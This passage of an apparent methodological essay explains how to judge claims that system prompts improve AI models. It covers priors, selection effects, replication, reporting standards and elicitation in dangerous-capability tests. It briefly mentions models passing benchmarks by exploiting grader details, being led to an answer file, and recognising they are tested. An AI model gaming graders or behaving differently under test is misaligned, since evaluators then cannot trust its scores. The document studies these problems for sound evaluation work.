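Suppose 1,000 people each publish a prompt, and 50 of the prompts really raise scores by at least five points. The prior probability, meaning the chance that such a claim is true before anyone looks at the result, is then 5%. Each prompt gets one test with 80% power, so 40 of the 50 good prompts pass. The test has a one-sided false-positive rate of 5%, so 47 or 48 of the 950 useless prompts also pass. Only about 46% of the prompts that pass really work. In general,

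chance that a positive result is true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this calculation famous in medicine.

If each published result is the best of ten independent tries, a useless prompt has ten chances to pass. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the chance that the claim is true falls from 46% to about 10%. A clean replication tests only the published prompt, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If it succeeds, the chance that the claim is true rises to 93% if the published result came from a single try, and to 63% if it was the best of ten.

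| Prior | One positive result | With one replication | Best of ten tries | With one replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 2% | 24% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 33% | 89% |

An ordinary positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16 (80% divided by 5%), while a positive result from the best of ten drafts multiplies them by only 2. Picking the best of ten therefore makes the evidence eight times weaker, whatever the prior. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) has a more general model in which selection and leaked answers also exaggerate the odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the prior or the power. The table keeps the power at 80% throughout, but if all ten drafts worked equally well, at least one would almost certainly pass, and the 10% would become 12%.

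Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to Ioannidis in a paper with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that using only "significant" or "not significant" throws away information. With a 5% prior and the same test, a result that only just reaches p = 0.05 raises the chance that the claim is true to about 12%, and one with p = 0.001 raises it to about 84%. The 46% is an average over all significant results.

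The invented protocol scored above the minimum needed to pass. The best of ten useless drafts would gain 16 or more questions about 5% of the time. If every draft truly added ten questions, the best would gain 16 or more about 60% of the time. The result multiplies the odds that the drafts help by about 12, raising a 5% prior to just under 40%.

These figures account for chance but not for a faulty grader or a weak baseline. Ioannidis covers such faults with a bias term, the share of results that would have been negative but come out positive because of the fault. With a bias of 20%, the 46% falls to about 16%. Goodman and Greenland object that a term like this stops any study from being convincing. The objection has some merit, because at 20% no single result can multiply the odds that a claim is true by more than five, however large the test. For prompts, a tester with the saved outputs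 can look for the fault, which is better than guessing the bias. Until somebody does, a replication with the same faulty grader adds nothing.

A failed replication also counts as evidence if it was large enough. One with 80% power lowers the 46% to about 15%, but one with 30% power lowers it only to about 38%.

When several people have tested a prompt, the number of successes matters. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to several studies. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and 80% power, a claim with at least three positive results out of ten is about 90% likely to be true, compared with 20% for a claim with at least one. But they assume that all ten studies report their results. If 200 people try a useless prompt and only the satisfied ones post about it, readers may see ten successes and no failures.

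### Where the prior comes from

How plausible a claim is before testing depends on exactly what is claimed. A prompt that supplies facts about a task is likely to help with that task, but a page of general advice is unlikely to raise a frontier model's reasoning scores by five points.

The best source for a prior is the record of similar claims, and that record is good for instructions written for a particular task. SkillsBench tests coding agents with and without "skills" that people wrote for each task. Zhang and Long reanalysed 7,554 of its public runs in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026). Scores rose significantly on 26 of 83 tasks and didn't fall significantly on any, so a prior of 20% or more is reasonable for this kind of text.

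Some of those gains come from knowing how the grader works. In one task, the agent has to calculate a distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary to within 0.01 km of the reference answer. Zhang and Long tried three methods, and only one, a specific map projection, passed. That projection appears in the skill but not in the task description. Three tasks whose descriptions have gaps like this gained about 75 points on average. Excluding them lowers the average gain across the benchmark only from 18.7 points to 16.1.

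Expert personas and general reasoning protocols have a much worse record on current models. Retests by Ku, Kassis, and Basil and colleagues mostly found little or no gain, so a prior of 1% to 5% seems fair for a claim of a large, general improvement. A direct instruction against a specific bad habit deserves a higher prior, because such instructions have worked several times, though not on every model or task.

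Large replication projects in the social sciences have confirmed around half of the findings they tested, according to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. If the original studies and the replications all had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a 50% replication rate would imply a prior probability of about 9% that a tested hypothesis was true. The original studies probably had less power and more selective reporting than this calculation assumes, so 9% is only a rough guide for claims about system prompts.

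A tester could also ask a few experts for their estimates before showing them any scores. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast the results of replications. Betting markets were right about 76 of 104 replications (73%) and a survey about 68 of 103 (66%), according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*.

Publication alone is a poor reason for a high prior. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated that 58% of the image classification papers it reviewed from one large conference had a more than 30% chance that the winning method wasn't really better than the runner-up.

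Nobody can set a prior precisely, so it is best to try several. If a claim looks convincing with a prior of 20% but hopeless with a prior of 1%, the evidence is too weak to settle it. After one positive result, those priors rise to 80% and 14%, but after a clean replication they reach 98% and 72%.

### Checks in order of cost

These are the checks for the invented protocol, ordered from least to most effort. "Useful" here means a gain of at least five points, which the tester decided in advance would matter.

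| Check | Extra work | Result that ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the transcripts and the grader | An hour or two | The gain is no longer useful once the marks are corrected |
| 2. Add only the suspected key sentence to the baseline | 198 answers | The sentence gives the same gain |
| 3. Try a placebo prompt | 198 answers | The placebo gives the same gain |
| 4. Match the computation | About 400 more plain answers, for a vote of three | The vote does as well |
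| 5. Repeat the paired runs | About 1,600 answers, for four more runs of each prompt | The confidence interval rules out a useful gain |
| 6. Use fresh questions | About 1,000 answers, and 500 new questions | The interval rules out a useful gain |
| 7. Change the model | About 1,000 answers | The interval rules out a useful gain on that model |
| 8. Have someone else run it | Another person's time | A large enough test rules out a useful gain |

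Quick checks should come first because they often make the slow ones unnecessary. Suppose reading the transcripts takes 2 hours and exposes half of all false claims, while an outside replication takes 40 hours and exposes 80%. A tester who reads first spends an average of 22 hours on a false claim (2 + 0.5 × 40), compared with just over 40 for one who starts with the replication.

The order also makes sense because later checks depend on earlier ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes evaluation as a chain in which a weak task or verifier can invalidate every later conclusion.

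Several of these results rule out only one version of the claim. For example, if a single sentence in the prompt produces the whole gain, the new claim to check is that this sentence improves performance.

The second check also works on harnesses. Zeng and colleagues found that two programs for improving harnesses had raised two models' scores by 16 to 32 points on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The original harness kept only the last two steps of the agent's history. In one run, one of the programs changed only that setting, and the score rose by 29 points. The improvement was real, but a developer could have achieved most of it by editing one line.

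A p-value above 0.05 doesn't end the inquiry while the confidence interval still includes a useful gain.

Without collecting new answers, the tester can also check the analysis by shuffling the labels "with the prompt" and "without the prompt" at random within each question and repeating the whole analysis. Any average gain that remains comes from the analysis. Zhang and Long used this check on a rule that decided when to load a skill based on how well the agent scored without one. The rule appeared to add 2 to 3 points in the logs, but it appeared to add 4 to 7 with shuffled labels, which remove any effect of the skills. The analysis used the same no-skill scores to make the decision and to measure the result, so it kept the lucky scores and replaced the unlucky ones. The rule produced no significant improvement on runs that were not used to make the decision.

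### Matching the evidence to the claim

NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. Claims about prompts often have the same problem, and the evidence they need depends on how far they reach and what happens if they are wrong. If *p* is the chance that the prompt works, using it makes sense when

*p* × benefit if it works > (1 − *p*) × loss if it doesn't

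**"It helps on my task."** If the benefit of a working prompt is ten times the tokens and trouble wasted on a useless one, a prompt is worth using whenever the probability *p* that it works is above 9%. Even the best of ten tries with a 5% prior just clears that low bar. A user can skip the placebo, the second model and the outside tester. The test should use the user's own model, harness and recent cases, with the current prompt as the baseline, and the grader should reward what the user needs.

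The test needs repeating because results on a single task vary widely. On one SkillsBench task, which involves grouping clouds on Mars, scores were 38.1 points higher with the skill in an early batch of runs and 28.2 points lower in a later one, although the skill files were identical. The batches used different models and at most three runs of each set-up with and without the skill, and Zhang and Long found no significant effect on this task overall.

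The claim **"It raises general ability"** needs all eight checks, on several benchmarks that the tester lists beforehand, with at least two families of models and more than one harness. For the three models that SkillsBench's leaderboard lists in two harnesses, skills added an average of 20.9 points in the companies' own command-line tools but 15.3 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. OpenHands lists 48 built-in skills in most of the runs with task skills that the maintainers examined, and in four of the six runs that were supposed to have no skills. That may not explain the difference, but it shows how hard it is to give two harnesses the same baseline.

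Wrongly believing that a prompt makes a model safer can do more damage than missing a real improvement, because a company may relax other precautions. If trusting a prompt that doesn't work does 20 times as much harm as a working one does good, the probability that it works has to exceed 95% to justify relying on it. The failures that matter are also often rare. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 runs, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would complete 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that a prompt cuts the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs nearly 4,700 runs with the prompt and as many with the one it is compared against.

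Safety claims need more than averages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks evaluators to report how severe the failures were as well as how many there were. A prompt that prevents fifty badly formatted answers but causes the agent to delete one database has not made the agent safer. The comment also recommends rewording the requests and running each task several times (the researchers use five runs).

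### Standards for reporting and outside verification

No public body certifies system prompts, but several have written rules for testing models that apply to prompts almost unchanged. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft tells evaluators to write down what they want to measure, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It also suggests considering results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for judging an agent's safety.

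*Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators advice from ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It complements the NIST draft and often refers readers there for more detail. It tells evaluators to record every setting they tried or discarded, keep full logs, and fix and review their plan before they start. It also lists tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score as one of the most common and serious mistakes in this kind of work.

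The proposed remedy is to use two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This split is poorly suited to proving that a prompt works. With 198 questions, the final test would have about 50, too few to reliably detect a gain smaller than about 18 points. The absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage, as acknowledged in a footnote. Someone testing a prompt should first work out how many questions the final comparison needs and tune on the rest.

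These ideas also have some basis in binding law, or something close to it. According to the International Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the evaluations it covers to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test. The code is aimed at model developers, so someone who writes a popular prompt has no such duty.

ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, comes closest to verifying wrappers. It set up its verification scheme partly because self-reported scores often differ in their prompting methods and can't be compared, as ARC Prize (2025) explained. Anyone can list a result on its community leaderboard after a light review, but the foundation verifies only a few that it considers exceptional. To qualify, the authors have to:

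- publish the full solution as open source;
- supply a notebook that runs with one click and finishes in under 12 hours;
- keep the running costs within $10,000;
- score about as well on hidden questions as on public ones.

Hidden and public scores are allowed to differ by up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can therefore check wrappers. In its 2025 results, ARC Prize listed a verified system built around Gemini 3 Pro alongside the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task.

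These rules are good at catching memorised answers and code that nobody else can run. They are less good at ruling out chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. The hidden set for ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. An honest entry could miss the three-point limit through bad luck, and a verified lead of a few points over a rival may be due to chance. Verification also confirms only the whole system's score, so to learn what the wrapper added, a reader still needs the same model's score without it, at the same cost.

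A prompt writer could meet the spirit of all these standards with one page and a folder containing the questions, the code and every answer. The page would give the six parts of a complete claim, the number of drafts, the tokens used by each prompt, a confidence interval and the plan written before the final test.

### "This costs too much"

Most of the early checks cost very little. Goedecke's test of the GeoGuessr prompt, for example, cost $15. The more demanding checks are for claims that have passed the early ones.

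The objection is stronger for long agent tasks, where a single attempt can cost several dollars. Running two prompts five times each on 500 such tasks would take 5,000 attempts, which few hobbyists can afford. They can still publish what they have and describe it accurately, for example as "27 of 40 conversations succeeded instead of 22, in one test". The person who makes a strong claim should bear most of the cost of supporting it. ARC Prize refunds up to $2,500 of that cost for each new verified high score.

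If someone likes the answers they get from a short prompt and nothing important depends on it, they can use the prompt without testing it.

### "Strict tests miss small real gains"

A test with 80% power misses one in five gains of the size it was designed to detect, and many more of the smaller ones. Zeng and colleagues report what is probably a real gain that would be easy to miss. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, optimised prompts raised scores by 2.7 to 3.8 points. Stricter grading made the gains larger, so a grading shortcut is an unlikely explanation, but gains of that size are close to the noise of a single run.

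An evaluator who finds a small gain with a confidence interval that includes zero should report the result as inconclusive, give the interval, and keep using the prompt if it costs nothing. Small gains matter most to companies with many users, and those companies have enough traffic to measure them. Suppose a support agent resolves 70% of its conversations. To detect a one-point improvement, the company needs about 33,000 conversations with each prompt. A company with a million conversations a month could collect them in about two days by randomly assigning one of the two prompts to each conversation.

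Testers with less data can sometimes measure a behaviour instead of the final result. If a prompt tells a coding agent to run the tests after each edit, the tester can count how often it does. In a preliminary analysis, Zeng and colleagues found that one such measure was 13 to 57 times less noisy than pass-or-fail scores. They point out that an agent that checks its work more often won't necessarily solve more tasks, so the measure can show that an instruction changed the agent's behaviour but not that the change was useful.

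### Tests for dangerous abilities

So far, the burden of proof has been on the person who says that a prompt works. In tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, it shifts to the person who says that the prompt doesn't work. These tests are meant to find out how much harm a determined person could do with a model, and a developer may use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs. If the evaluators ignore a prompt that works, they underestimate the danger.

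The same formula leads to a different decision when mistakes have different consequences. Suppose a new prompt, the best of ten tried, raises a model's score on a hacking test above the level at which the developer would add safeguards. With a 5% prior, the chance that the gain is real is only about 10%, which is far too low to advertise the prompt as an improvement. But if missing a real danger would be 50 times worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever that chance is above 2%, at least until a better test settles whether the gain is real.

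Some of the usual controls also lose their purpose. It doesn't matter whether the gain comes from the wording or from extra computation, since an attacker can use both. Success through retries also counts. If each attempt at a break-in has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64% of the time. A placebo prompt may show that the clever part of the original does nothing, but the model can still do the dangerous task.

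Evaluators need to work at elicitation, trying different prompts, formats and reasoning settings for each model. The International Network notes that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. To find the most each model can do, evaluators need the best prompt for that model, whereas comparing models under identical conditions requires the same prompt for all of them.

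The International Network warns that elicitation can also overestimate an ability if evaluators tune the prompts too closely to the test questions. Evaluators should therefore choose the best prompt on one set of tasks and test it on another. They also have to read the transcripts, because a prompt that leads a model to the answer file doesn't show that the model can help someone build a weapon. If the result remains uncertain, they should treat the dangerous ability as possibly present.

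Evaluators bear the heaviest burden of proof when their results are reassuring. "We found no dangerous ability" may only mean that they tried two prompts. To be credible, they have to report how many prompts and settings they tried, how much computation they allowed, whether the model refused or seemed to recognise the test, and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If scores were still rising, a determined outsider could probably get higher ones.
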